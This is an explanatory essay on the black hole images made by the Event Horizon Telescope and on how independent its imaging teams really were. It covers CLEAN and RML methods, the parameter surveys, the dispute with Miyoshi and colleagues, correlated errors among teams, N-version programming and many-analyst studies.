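The older family of methods, CLEAN, dates from 1974 and is the standard in radio astronomy. The program first makes a crude picture from the measured stripes alone, and this picture contains false blobs because the other stripes are missing. It finds the brightest spot, assumes that a point of light lies there, and subtracts a fraction of that point along with the blobs it would produce. It repeats this until it meets a stopping rule, then blurs the resulting list of points to about the resolution of the telescope.

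A CLEAN user must decide when to stop, how much weight to give each telescope, and which parts of the picture the program may search for points. The search area, called the window, matters most when the data are sparse, because it keeps the program from placing light in the wrong part of the sky. The list of points fits the data, but the published picture is a blurred version of that list and does not quite fit them.

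The newer family, regularized maximum likelihood (RML), works in the opposite direction. The program starts with a trial picture, calculates what the telescopes would have recorded if the picture were true, and adjusts the pixels to reduce a total score:

*J* = Σ *α* χ² − Σ *β* *S*

Each χ² measures the mismatch between the picture and one type of data, such as closure phases. It is close to 1 when the mismatch is about as large as the expected noise. Each *S*, called a regularizer, measures a quality that the imager prefers, such as smoothness. The weights *α* and *β* determine how much each term counts. In the toy example, preferring smoothness would give 2, 2, 2, 2, and preferring to leave much of the sky dark would give something like 4, 4, 0, 0. If *β* is too large, the program returns a picture with the preferred qualities that no longer fits the measurements.

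RML can fit closure phases directly, which CLEAN cannot, and it can show slightly finer detail, but the imager has to choose the regularizers, their weights, and the width of the picture. The width matters more than the number of pixels. Two of the collaboration's programs used a field 128 microarcseconds wide, which at a resolution of 25 microarcseconds contains at most about 26 independent patches, regardless of pixel count.

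Both methods also require an assumption about total brightness, which radio astronomers measure in janskys. Telescopes a few kilometres apart recorded about 1.2 janskys from M87, but this included light from the jet of matter shooting out of the galaxy's centre. The next closest pair, in Arizona and Mexico, were so far apart that they detected only the compact source. No pair covered the scales in between, so each imager had to decide how much of the 1.2 janskys belonged in the picture.

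### Seven weeks without contact

Before the 2017 observations, the collaboration practised on synthetic data generated from known pictures. In these imaging challenges, participants independently reconstructed the hidden picture and uploaded their attempts to a website, which automatically compared them with the true picture and with one another. Participants learned from the comparisons which kinds of feature were likely to be real and which their methods tended to introduce.

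In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) gave three reasons to worry that its members might convince themselves of an image the data didn't support. Their network had fewer sites than usual, nobody had used this technique to image any source at this wavelength, and there was no comparable image of a black hole to check theirs against. The collaboration therefore divided the imagers into four teams. Teams 1 and 2 focused on regularized maximum likelihood (RML) methods, and Teams 3 and 4 mainly used the CLEAN algorithm.

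The teams were not allowed to discuss their images or the quality of the data, including which telescopes seemed unreliable. A remark such as "ignore Mexico in the first hour" could have led two teams to discard the same data and produce images with the same distortion. Apart from these restrictions, each team could prepare the data and make its image however it liked. The teams tested the procedure on other objects that the telescopes had observed in 2017.

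All four teams started with an early engineering release of the data for 11 April, one of four nights when the telescopes observed M87. The collaboration chose that night for its good coverage and steady calibration, especially at the Mexican telescope. The telescopes made 22 recordings of M87 that night, compared with 7 on 10 April. The teams used waves of one polarization because one of the Hawaiian telescopes had recorded only that one.

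After seven weeks, the teams submitted their images to the comparison website. Software checked how well the images agreed, partly with a score that equals 1 for identical pictures, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact negatives. The teams compared the pictures themselves only after this check.

The collaboration called this procedure blind imaging, but the teams were blind only to each other's work. Each team could see its own image as it developed and knew that theory predicted a ring, so the collaboration used independent teams but did not blind the result in the sense used in earlier sections.

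### Four rings

All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. They differed considerably in the ring's thickness, its brightness and how the light varied around it. Some of the differences had simple causes. The CLEAN teams had blurred their images and the RML teams had not, and Team 1 had put more than twice as much light into its image as the others.

| Team | Method | Assumed compact brightness (janskys) | χ² for closure phases, early data | Same, later data | Same, later data with 10% extra error |
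|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RML | 0.94 | 2.06 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 2 | RML | 0.43 | 2.48 | 5.40 | 0.95 |
| 3 | CLEAN | 0.42 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 1.11 |
| 4 | CLEAN | 0.42 | 2.33 | 1.89 | 0.48 |

The four images fitted the data the teams used about equally well. When the collaboration later tested them on a better-calibrated release, Team 2's image did much worse, but allowing for an additional 10% error brought the misfit scores of all four close to 1 or below. The fit was therefore little help in choosing the best image. Closure phases could not settle the dispute over brightness either, because they stay the same if every part of the compact source becomes twice as bright.

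The collaboration also estimated the compact brightness without making an image. Its own data gave a range of 0.56 to 1.03 janskys, and adding observations at longer wavelengths narrowed this to 0.56 to 0.82, both at 95% confidence. Team 1's value was within the first range but above the second. The other three teams had agreed almost exactly on a value below both. The ranges depend on strict assumptions about the telescopes' errors, so they do not prove those three teams wrong, but they show that separate teams can agree closely on a doubtful value.

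The teams' agreement on the ring was stronger evidence because they could not copy one another and because the ring appeared with two different methods, which made different assumptions about brightness. A single team's habits are unlikely to explain that, though critics who reanalysed the data have disputed whether the ring is real.

### Choosing the settings by rule

Each of the four images still depended on its team's judgement about many settings. In the second stage, the collaboration stopped keeping the teams separate and tried to choose the settings by a rule instead.

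The collaboration wrote three scripted programs that could each make an image without anyone adjusting it. DIFMAP used CLEAN, while eht-imaging and SMILI used RML with different software and different regularizers. The collaboration then ran each program with every combination of settings on a coarse grid, deliberately including values that it expected to work badly. The DIFMAP grid had four values of compact brightness, two stopping rules, six weights for ALMA (the large array in Chile), seven window sizes and three ways of weighting the measurements, for a total of 1,008 combinations. The eht-imaging grid had 37,500 combinations and the SMILI grid had 10,800.

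Nobody knew what M87 really looked like, so the collaboration needed known pictures to judge the settings. It designed four:

- a ring 44 microarcseconds across
- a crescent of the same size, brightest in the south
- a filled disk 70 microarcseconds across
- two separate blobs, 32 microarcseconds apart

These shapes look nothing alike, but the collaboration chose their sizes so that all four would produce the main features of the M87 signal strengths, including two deep dips at particular telescope separations. The signal strengths alone therefore could not identify a ring. The collaboration calculated what the telescopes would have recorded from each source, with the same gaps in coverage, realistic noise, and larger errors for the Mexican telescope. A different simulator gave comparable results. Because two of the sources had no ring, settings that tended to turn everything into a ring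 would score badly on them.

The collaboration selected settings in two steps. First, it rejected any combination whose image of M87 had a χ² of 2 or more on any of the four nights, with a 10% error allowance for DIFMAP. Second, it compared the images of the synthetic sources with the true pictures. A reconstruction scored 15 if it differed from the true picture as much as a copy of that picture blurred by 15 microarcseconds did. To pass, a combination's average score over the four sources had to be below the telescope's resolution of about 25 microarcseconds. The process left 30 combinations for DIFMAP, 1,572 for eht-imaging and 529 for SMILI, between 3% and 5% of each program's total. Each program's final images of M87 used its best-scoring combination.

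The winning eht-imaging settings performed unevenly, which their average score does not show. They scored about 9 on the ring and the crescent but 18 on the disk, so they reproduced ring-like sources roughly twice as sharply. All the scores were still better than the telescope's nominal resolution, and the settings correctly reproduced the disk as a disk.

Tuning the programs on four shapes might also have left them able to reproduce only those shapes. To check, the collaboration left out one source at a time, chose the settings again using the other three, and then imaged the missing source. When it left out the disk, for example, all three programs still produced a disk after being tuned on only a ring, a crescent and two blobs. The final settings also gave a good image of a frame from a physical simulation of gas around a black hole, although the frame contained finer detail than any of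 the four sources.

This test could not reveal problems common to all four sources. Each had its compact light within 70 microarcseconds and a compact brightness of 0.6 janskys. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration argued that settings which missed bright light further out would have failed the χ² test on M87, because such light would make the measurements vary in ways that a small picture could not fit. The best settings for DIFMAP and SMILI assumed a compact brightness of 0.5 janskys, although the true value in the synthetic data was 0.6, so settings can produce the most accurate picture even when one of their assumptions is wrong.

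The four teams' images also influenced the second stage. DIFMAP needed a window in which to search for light, and the collaboration used the structure common to those early images to guide where it placed the window. The collaboration tried window diameters from 40 to 100 microarcseconds, so it did not impose the size of the ring.

The collaboration ran three programs on the data from each of four nights, producing twelve final images. Each showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across with a dark centre and a brighter southern side. The collaboration's main published images came from this second stage, not from the four teams' original images.

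### Five teams for the Milky Way's black hole

The telescopes had also observed Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, during the same weeks in 2017. It has about 4 million solar masses and should cast a shadow about 50 microarcseconds across, slightly larger than M87's. But it is over a thousand times lighter than M87's black hole, so gas circles it in much less time. Its appearance can change within minutes, while the telescopes need hours to collect enough stripe patterns for an image. Gas between the Earth and the centre of the galaxy also blurs the view.

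The collaboration used separate teams again in the second half of 2019, when five teams made images independently, according to *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2022). All found a feature about 50 microarcseconds in size, but they disagreed about its shape. Many of the images contained a ring, but some teams obtained images without one that also fitted the data reasonably well. The rings also differed in where they were brightest.

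The collaboration learned from this disagreement which alternatives it had to rule out. For the second stage, it built seven synthetic sources that changed over time, instead of four static ones. Three were rings: an even one, a crescent, and one with a bright spot that circled every 30 minutes. The others were a round disk, an elliptical disk, a single point and a pair of points. The collaboration included the single point and the pair of points because teams had produced images without rings.

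It also began requiring each combination of settings to reach a set score on every source instead of doing well on average, which closed the loophole in the M87 test. But the collaboration lowered that score by 5%, because a still picture of a moving source can never match perfectly and too few settings would otherwise have passed. The three programs from 2019 tried about 175,000 combinations in total, and about 10,000 passed. A fourth program, Themis, searched for the whole range of pictures consistent with the data and estimated how probable each one was.

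For the best night, 7 April, at least 95% of the images from each of the three older programs showed a ring after the collaboration corrected for the blurring gas, as did all the corresponding Themis images. The older programs' remaining images had various shapes but also fitted the data acceptably, so the collaboration could not reject them for poor fit.

The case for a ring therefore depended on the synthetic data. When the true source was an even ring, the three older programs missed it with at most 2% of the passing settings. When it was a single point, they produced a false ring with 3% to 11% of those settings. A physical simulation that contained a ring gave much the same mixture of images as Sagittarius A*, mostly rings with a few other shapes. The collaboration concluded that the evidence for a ring was compelling, but warned against reading the 95% as a probability, because the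 share depends on which settings the programs tried. The 6 April data were weaker. From that night alone, Themis produced mostly broken rings or shapes without a ring, but the two nights together gave clear rings.

The published picture is an average of all the groups of images, including the small group without a ring. The overview paper, *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2022), gave the ring's diameter as 51.8 ± 2.3 microarcseconds. The position of the bright spots, on which the five teams had disagreed in 2019, was still uncertain.

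## Does the four teams' agreement show that the ring is real?

The agreement shows that the ring did not come from one team's habits. It can't show much more, because all four teams used the same recordings from the same few telescopes and knew what theory predicted. In 2022 three astronomers in Japan reanalysed the public data and argued that the ring came from what the teams had in common. Their dispute with the collaboration is about the gaps in the telescopes' coverage and how much of the sky the imagers let their programs fill.

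### The argument from agreement

Philosophers of science call a result robust when researchers reach it by several methods that depend on different assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder (2024) argue in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* that the case for the M87 image rests on this kind of robustness. Any inference from data relies on background assumptions, for instance that a CLEAN program stopped at a sensible point. If one of these assumptions is false, the methods that don't need it still support the conclusion. Robustness matters most when nobody can repeat the experiment with a different instrument, and no other array could have seen a ring this small.

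The BICEP2 experiment illustrates the danger of relying on a single route to a result. Its team claimed to have found traces of gravitational waves from the early universe. Dust can produce the same pattern, and the team's model of the dust was wrong. Data from the Planck satellite showed in the same year that dust could account for the whole signal. Without Planck, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

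The four teams' agreement is evidence for the ring only if each team's method could have produced a different image. The collaboration has good evidence that the methods could, since its programs produced a disk from synthetic data for a disk and two blobs from synthetic data for two blobs. Doboszewski and Elder add that one of the practice challenges before 2019 used a picture of Frosty the Snowman. The programs also produced consistent images of 3C 279, a quasar that the telescopes observed in the same campaign, and those images did not show a ring.

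The routes must also not rely on the same false assumption. Doboszewski and Elder discuss dark matter simulations that agreed only because they had the same numerical fault. They think a shared fault is very unlikely for M87 because CLEAN and RML have little in common in concept or code. The only physical assumption they find in all three of the collaboration's final programs concerns the brightness of the compact source.

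The philosopher Galina Weinstein is more sceptical. She argues that at most one of several conflicting methods can be right, so if the right one is a fourth that nobody tried, we learn nothing from the agreement of the other three. Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging program is more like an instrument than a description of the black hole, so it can't be true or false, and several imperfect instruments can all be good enough to detect a ring. This is a good answer to Weinstein, but it leaves the problem that all the programs used data from the same telescopes.

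The collaboration limited its claims to what the methods agreed on. For its most cautious image of each night, it blurred the sharper RML images to match the CLEAN image and averaged all three. Doboszewski and Elder compare this to widening an error bar. Blurring and averaging remove details that appear in only one image, but they keep any mistake that appears in all three.

### What the teams had in common

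Everyone on the four teams expected a ring, so separating them could not remove that expectation. Doboszewski and Elder describe the purpose of the separate teams as largely social and warn that people with similar training and careers may make similar choices without talking to each other. They add that a trained astronomer could see signs of a ring in the signal strengths before making any picture.

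Those signs are two dips in the signal from M87. According to the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, the signal almost vanished when two telescopes were about 3.4 billion wavelengths apart, and again at about 8.3 billion. A thin, even ring with an angular diameter of *d* radians produces its first dip at a separation of 0.766/*d* wavelengths and its second at 1.757/*d*. The first dip therefore implies a diameter of 46 microarcseconds and the second 44. These diameters agree closely, but they don't prove that the ring is real, because the collaboration found in its own tests that two blobs can produce similar dips.

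The teams knew from theory what shape to look for, but the predicted size of the shadow varied by a factor of two because astronomers disagreed about the black hole's mass. The motions of stars implied about 6 billion solar masses and the motions of gas about 3.5 billion. A ring of about 40 microarcseconds fits the larger mass. The teams' expectations could therefore have led them towards a ring, but would not have forced them all to the same diameter.

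The teams also shared the data processing that came before imaging, so a fault there would have affected all their images. Closure phases and closure amplitudes offer some protection because errors at individual telescopes cancel out of them. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration estimated that the remaining systematic errors were below 2 degrees in the closure phases and 4% in the closure amplitudes, which is too small to create a ring.

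Closure quantities do not make up for missing measurements, however. All the teams had data from the same ten pairs of sites, so they had the same gaps. Every team also had to restrict the area of sky in which its program could place light, and the collaboration warned that a wrong restriction can create false structure.

### How gaps could make a ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, argue that this happened. They were surprised that the published image contained no trace of M87's jet, which is prominent at longer wavelengths. They reanalysed the public data with CLEAN and self-calibration and found a bright core, a knot of light about 33 microarcseconds to its north-west, a fainter spot 83 microarcseconds west of the core, and weak emission along the jet, but no ring.

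They explain the published ring as follows:

1. The pairs of telescopes recorded stripes of many widths, but none between 44 and 46 microarcseconds and very few near 42, the diameter of the ring.
2. Because those stripes are missing, a crude picture of a single point of light has false peaks about 45 microarcseconds to either side of the real one. They are more than 70% as high as the real peak.
3. CLEAN is meant to remove false peaks. But the collaboration's DIFMAP script allows it to place light only in a circular window 60 microarcseconds wide, centred 22 microarcseconds north of the middle of the picture. That circle contains the real peak near its southern edge, part of the false peak to the north, a ridge of false light to the east, and a dark patch between them. Together they resemble a ring that is brighter in the south.
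4. Self-calibration then adjusts the data to fit this picture, so the next round of CLEAN reproduces it more clearly.

When Miyoshi and colleagues removed the window from the DIFMAP script, the ring disappeared and a core and knot appeared. They also widened the window in steps, using data they had already calibrated to fit the ring. The ring was still recognisable at 120 microarcseconds but was gone at 240. The other two programs used a field of 128 microarcseconds, which is close to the width at which the ring began to break up.

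In another test, they simulated perfect data from a single point of light. They got a ring when they set self-calibration to assume a ring and used a narrow window, and two points when they set it to assume two points. With so few telescopes, self-calibration can therefore impose a wrong assumption even on data without noise. But the collaboration's script works differently, since it starts by assuming a single point.

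Miyoshi and colleagues' tests of the script itself are less favourable to their theory. Given perfect data from a single point, the script produced a single point even with the narrow window. When the source was a core with a knot, it lost the knot in 11 of 12 attempts, and it often put one of two points in the wrong place. It also blurred some very thin rings. These are good reasons to distrust the script, but the team reports no case in which it turned a source without a ring into a ring. If gaps and a narrow window were enough, at least one of these tests should have produced a false ring. A false ring may also require the errors in the real data, which the simulated data lacked because it contained only random noise or none.

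They also tested only the CLEAN script, reasoning that one method was enough because all three had given essentially the same image. That reasoning is weak, because the RML programs do not start from a crude picture with false peaks and can fit closure phases directly. The gaps affect RML too, but someone would have to show that they produce the same ring in its images.

### Two pictures that fit about equally well

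The core and knot also have problems. Miyoshi and colleagues acknowledge that a bright spot at the western edge of their image is not real. They left the signal strengths uncalibrated because trying to calibrate them did not improve the fit. The spot west of the core also vanishes if they remove all restrictions on where CLEAN may place light.

Their procedure was also open to expectation bias. They drew eight windows to follow the known shape of the jet, ran more than 100 rounds of trial-and-error imaging, and picked their final images by how well they matched the closure phases. They expected a jet, as the collaboration expected a shadow, and like the collaboration they did not blind their analysis.

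Closure phases don't show which image is right. For the first two nights, the typical mismatch was 40.5 degrees for the core and knot and 38.5 for the ring. For the last two, it was 43.2 for the core and knot and 43.7 for the ring. Miyoshi and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the ring on this evidence must accept their image too. That is fair, but the evidence doesn't favour their image over the ring.

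They do claim that their image fits the signal strengths better than the ring does. In the first two nights' data, the scatter of the mismatch, relative to the size of the signal, was 0.54 for their image and 0.93 for the ring. But their image contains thousands of separate points of light spread over a wide area, which gives it much more freedom to fit the data. As they point out, they had also adjusted the data to each image by self-calibration before comparing the two, so the comparison mostly tests whether each image is consistent with its own calibration.

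Both images also require large corrections at some telescopes. At times, the signal from the Mexican telescope needed a correction by a factor of about 30. Miyoshi and colleagues say that if such corrections discredit one image, they also discredit the other.

### How the early images shaped the CLEAN window

The four teams worked separately, but the collaboration later used their images to help place the DIFMAP window, so the final DIFMAP image does not independently confirm the early ones.

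The circular window could not have forced CLEAN to draw a ring, because CLEAN could place light anywhere inside it, including the centre, as it did for the synthetic disk. But the window did prevent CLEAN from finding anything much larger than a ring. The window was also positioned on the assumption that the light lies mostly north of the brightest point, as it would for a ring with a bright southern edge.

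The collaboration said it kept the window small because a wider one would let CLEAN add large features that the array could barely constrain, since it had few short separations between telescopes. *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2022) quotes this explanation. In the examples the collaboration published, only windows of 60, 70 and 80 microarcseconds passed its tests. Miyoshi and colleagues add that the images with the widest window, 100 microarcseconds, look noticeably different.

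Both sides can plausibly explain why the ring disappears in a wide window, which makes the dispute hard to settle. If the source is compact, a wide window lets CLEAN scatter light into false peaks, which breaks up a real ring. But if the source extends further, a narrow window makes CLEAN put light in the wrong place. The ring's disappearance is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seems.

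Tests on the synthetic sources cannot distinguish these cases, because all the sources' compact light lay within about 70 microarcseconds. The collaboration added a jet to them, but it consisted of three smooth patches between 200 and 1,000 microarcseconds across. Miyoshi and colleagues object that the array cannot detect smooth patches that large, so the test could not show how a jet made of small bright spots would affect the image.

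The collaboration answered that any settings missing bright light further out would not have fit the M87 data. Miyoshi and colleagues reply that the collaboration never tested this on simulated data. The collaboration justified its small window by saying that CLEAN can add false light over a wide area and still fit data from a compact source. Miyoshi and colleagues point out that, if so, a compact image might also fit data from a wide source.

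The second argument is strongest for faint, smooth light, which hardly affects measurements at long separations. It is weaker for small, bright spots, which affect measurements at every separation. The spot 83 microarcseconds from the core in the rival image is about 25 thousandths of a jansky, compared with roughly 500 for the whole ring, so it might go unnoticed in most measurements but should be noticeable near the two dips. Simulating sources with such spots could test whether a narrow window still gives an acceptable fit.

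### The replies and the reanalyses

In June 2022, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration answered its critics on a web page, *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, writing that their work rested on "a flawed understanding of EHTC data and its methods". It maintains that rings appear under a wide range of assumptions, including different fields of view, and that the 2017 data contain too little information to show the large-scale jet. The page is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't identify the misunderstanding. Miyoshi and colleagues objected to this omission two months later.

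The page also lists four analyses by other groups that found a ring-like structure. Miyoshi and colleagues deny that they are independent confirmations, for a different reason in each case:

- Patel and colleagues ran the collaboration's own software. Their work shows that the published data and scripts do produce the published image, which is useful to know, but a fault in the scripts would affect both.
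- Arras and colleagues used what the critics regard as essentially the collaboration's method. A separate group might still catch programming mistakes, but would probably share any weakness of the method.
- Lockhart and Gralla began with a ring. They asked how narrow it was, so their analysis could not be a strong test of whether it existed.
- Carilli and Thyagarajan used CLEAN with self-calibration, like the critics, and tried several starting pictures. They obtained a ring when they started from a ring or a disk, but not when they started from one point, two points or a smooth blob.

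According to this account, only Patel and colleagues reused the collaboration's scripts. The critics' standard for independence is strict, since two groups can use the same kind of method and still check each other's work. But it is reasonable to ask what each reanalysis could have shown if the ring were not real.

Carilli and Thyagarajan's result is the most informative, and it gives some support to each side. The critics say that the image that started from a single point looks very much like their core and knot, which supports their view that the answer depends on what the analyst assumes at the start. But the image that started from a disk with no hole ended up with one, so the hole must have come from the data or the gaps in it.

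The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration also cites two later papers by its own members. Miyoshi and colleagues respond that one used SMILI, one of the three original programs, and that the other used a neural network apparently trained only on compact images. They are guessing about the network's training, and they do not show that it affected the result.

In 2024, the same three astronomers analyzed the 2017 data on the Milky Way's black hole. They again found no ring and proposed a slightly elongated disk instead.

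### What new observations can add

All of these analyses use observations from the same few nights in 2017. Comparing programs can reveal a fault in the software, and comparing teams can reveal an unusual choice, but neither can supply the stripes that the telescopes never recorded. Doboszewski and Elder say that the collaboration could vary the analysis but could not vary the data without making the gaps worse.

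New observations can test whether the ring is real, because the false peaks depend on where the telescopes are. When a telescope joins the array, it forms new pairs, and the gaps and false peaks change. A ring made of false peaks should then change size. A real ring would stay the same size, which depends on the black hole's mass and distance, though its bright side could move because that depends on the gas.

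The array observed M87 again in 2018, after a telescope in Greenland had joined. The resulting image, published in January 2024, showed a ring about 43 microarcseconds across, nearly the same size as before, but its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. In 2025 the collaboration compared images from 2017, 2018 and 2021, the last made after telescopes in France and at Kitt Peak in Arizona had joined. The ring's diameter had stayed almost constant, while the pattern of polarized light around it had changed considerably.

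Finding the same diameter in later observations is better evidence than another analysis of the 2017 data, because it is hard to see why false peaks would keep producing that diameter as the array grew. But most of the older telescopes took part each time, so the old and new gaps in coverage partly overlap, and the false peaks may not have moved far. Doboszewski and Elder also warn that later observations by the same collaboration come from much the same people using much the same methods. Those people also knew the size of the ring they had found in the 2017 data when they analysed the 2018 data.

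## How independent are teams that never speak to each other?

Teams that work apart, like those of the Event Horizon Telescope, can still make the same mistakes. Even a modest tendency to do so removes much of the benefit of adding teams.

### Averaging results with errors in common

Suppose that *n* teams measure the same quantity, and that each team's error has variance *v*, the square of its sigma. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the results has variance *v*/*n*, so four teams cut sigma in half. Now suppose that the errors of any two teams have a correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average becomes

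*v* (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the *n* errors, which contains *n* variances of *v* each and *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms of *rv* each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average.

If the correlation between teams' errors is *r* = 0.5 and each team's result has variance *v*, the average of four teams' results has a variance of 0.625*v*, compared with 0.25*v* for unrelated teams. With ten teams the variance is 0.55*v*, and adding more teams can't bring it below 0.5*v*. Four correlated teams reduce the variance as much as 1.6 unrelated teams would, and a hundred reduce it slightly less than two unrelated teams would.

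Each team's error can be split into a common part, with variance *rv*, and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)*v*. Averaging shrinks only the private part. The spread among the teams' answers also reflects only the private part, because the common part cancels when one answer is subtracted from another. With *r* = 0.5, the variance estimated from the spread would be 0.5*v* for each team. Someone who assumed the four teams were independent would divide this by four and report 0.125*v* for the average, a fifth of the true variance. As *r* increases, the teams agree more closely and this underestimate gets worse.

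### How much agreement is worth

The same thing happens when teams answer yes or no. Suppose four teams look for a signal and each has a 20% chance of getting the answer wrong by itself. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong 0.2^4 of the time, or 0.16%. Now add a 5% chance of a shared cause, such as a faulty calibration, that misleads every team. The chance that all four are wrong rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5%. With eight teams, the chance that they all err independently falls to about 3 in a million, but the chance that all eight are wrong is still about 5%.

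This weakens the evidence from unanimous teams. Suppose the shared cause always produces a false signal. Without it, four teams are 256 times as likely to all report a signal if the signal is real as if it isn't (41% against 0.16%). Allowing for the shared cause, they are only about 8.5 times as likely (44% against 5.2%). A single team's report would give a ratio of about 3.4, so the other three teams still add evidence, but far less than they would without the shared cause.

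The 5% figure is invented. Measuring the real one for black hole images would require many cases in which separate teams agreed and somebody later learned whether they were right. Software engineers can measure it for programs, because they can check a program's output against a correct one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Engineers used pairs of programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The case for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs, they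 should fail together once in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The tests were different for every student, since a common set would have removed the same faults from all the programs.

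They then ran each program on a million random tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Individually, the student programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test was expected in the million. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

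Students at different universities made the same mistakes in their programs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance alone, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the faults were natural misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest and got very similar answers. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

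About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove random slips and leave shared misconceptions. Both explanations probably apply to data analysis too. A colleague who reviews an analysis will notice a typing error more readily than an assumption she shares.

Separate versions still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed to give the right answer on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right on every test, because no more than eight ever failed together, but few projects could pay for 27 versions.

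The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of outside programming experience. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper left open whether the numbers would carry over to other programs and did not conclude that the method was useless.

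The experiment needed the 28th program as a reference for checking the other 27. Two earlier experiments had counted a pair of programs as correct whenever the two agreed, so they could not have detected a fault that gave both the same wrong answer. Astronomers who compare four images of M87 have the same problem because they have no reference image. Even with a reference, very rare shared failures are hard to rule out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

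Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance to make software versions differ. Hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent them. The Event Horizon Telescope did something similar when it assigned two families of imaging methods to different teams. So did Muon g-2, whose teams identified positrons in several ways.

### Many teams, one dataset

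Each of the 27 programs had one correct output, but an analyst working with messy data often has several defensible ways to proceed. A published paper normally shows only one of them. Many-analyst studies reveal the others by giving many teams the same question and dataset.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, paired with every referee they had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams first worked separately, then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could change their own approach.

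Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables such as a player's position, height or club. Ten teams had adjusted for club or league. The organisers asked them to repeat the analysis without that adjustment, because the data listed only each player's current club while the red cards came from his whole career.

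The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, with 95% intervals that extended to 11 and 79, and 26 of the 29 teams had estimates between 0.89 and 1.48. The very narrow intervals are more worrying. One team reported 1.20 to 1.21 and another 1.70 to 1.72, so at least one of them overstated its precision. Neither team accounted for the same players and referees appearing in many of the pairs. Someone who read only one of these two analyses would have thought the estimate was accurate to within a percent.

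Silberzahn and colleagues mostly failed to explain the spread. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were not significantly related to their results. The more expert teams disagreed about as much as the others, and so did the teams whose methods their peers rated highest. The researchers point out that making every team register its plan in advance would not have removed the variation, because defensible choices differ even when nobody has seen the data. Blinding would not have removed it either, for the same reason.

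Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether particular brain regions were active, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images for statistical testing in the same way, and that these differences affected their conclusions.

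In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To try to remove the usual incentives to seek a particular result, the organisers promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result, and the teams submitted their plans before running their models. The teams' 1,253 models still produced conflicting results. Slightly more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support.

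The teams also reached different conclusions. Some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12. Breznau and colleagues then recorded every decision the teams had made and tried to explain the results using the 107 most common ones. The recorded decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95% of the variation unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that the spread came from many small choices that analysts hardly notice as choices.

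Calling the variation among human teams "unexplained" is slightly misleading, because it may have ordinary causes that the study was too small to identify. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models and found that 23 known decisions explained only about 16% of the variation among them. The program's settings determine every simulated result, so most of the remaining variation presumably came from the way choices combine, which is hard to capture with data from only 71 teams.

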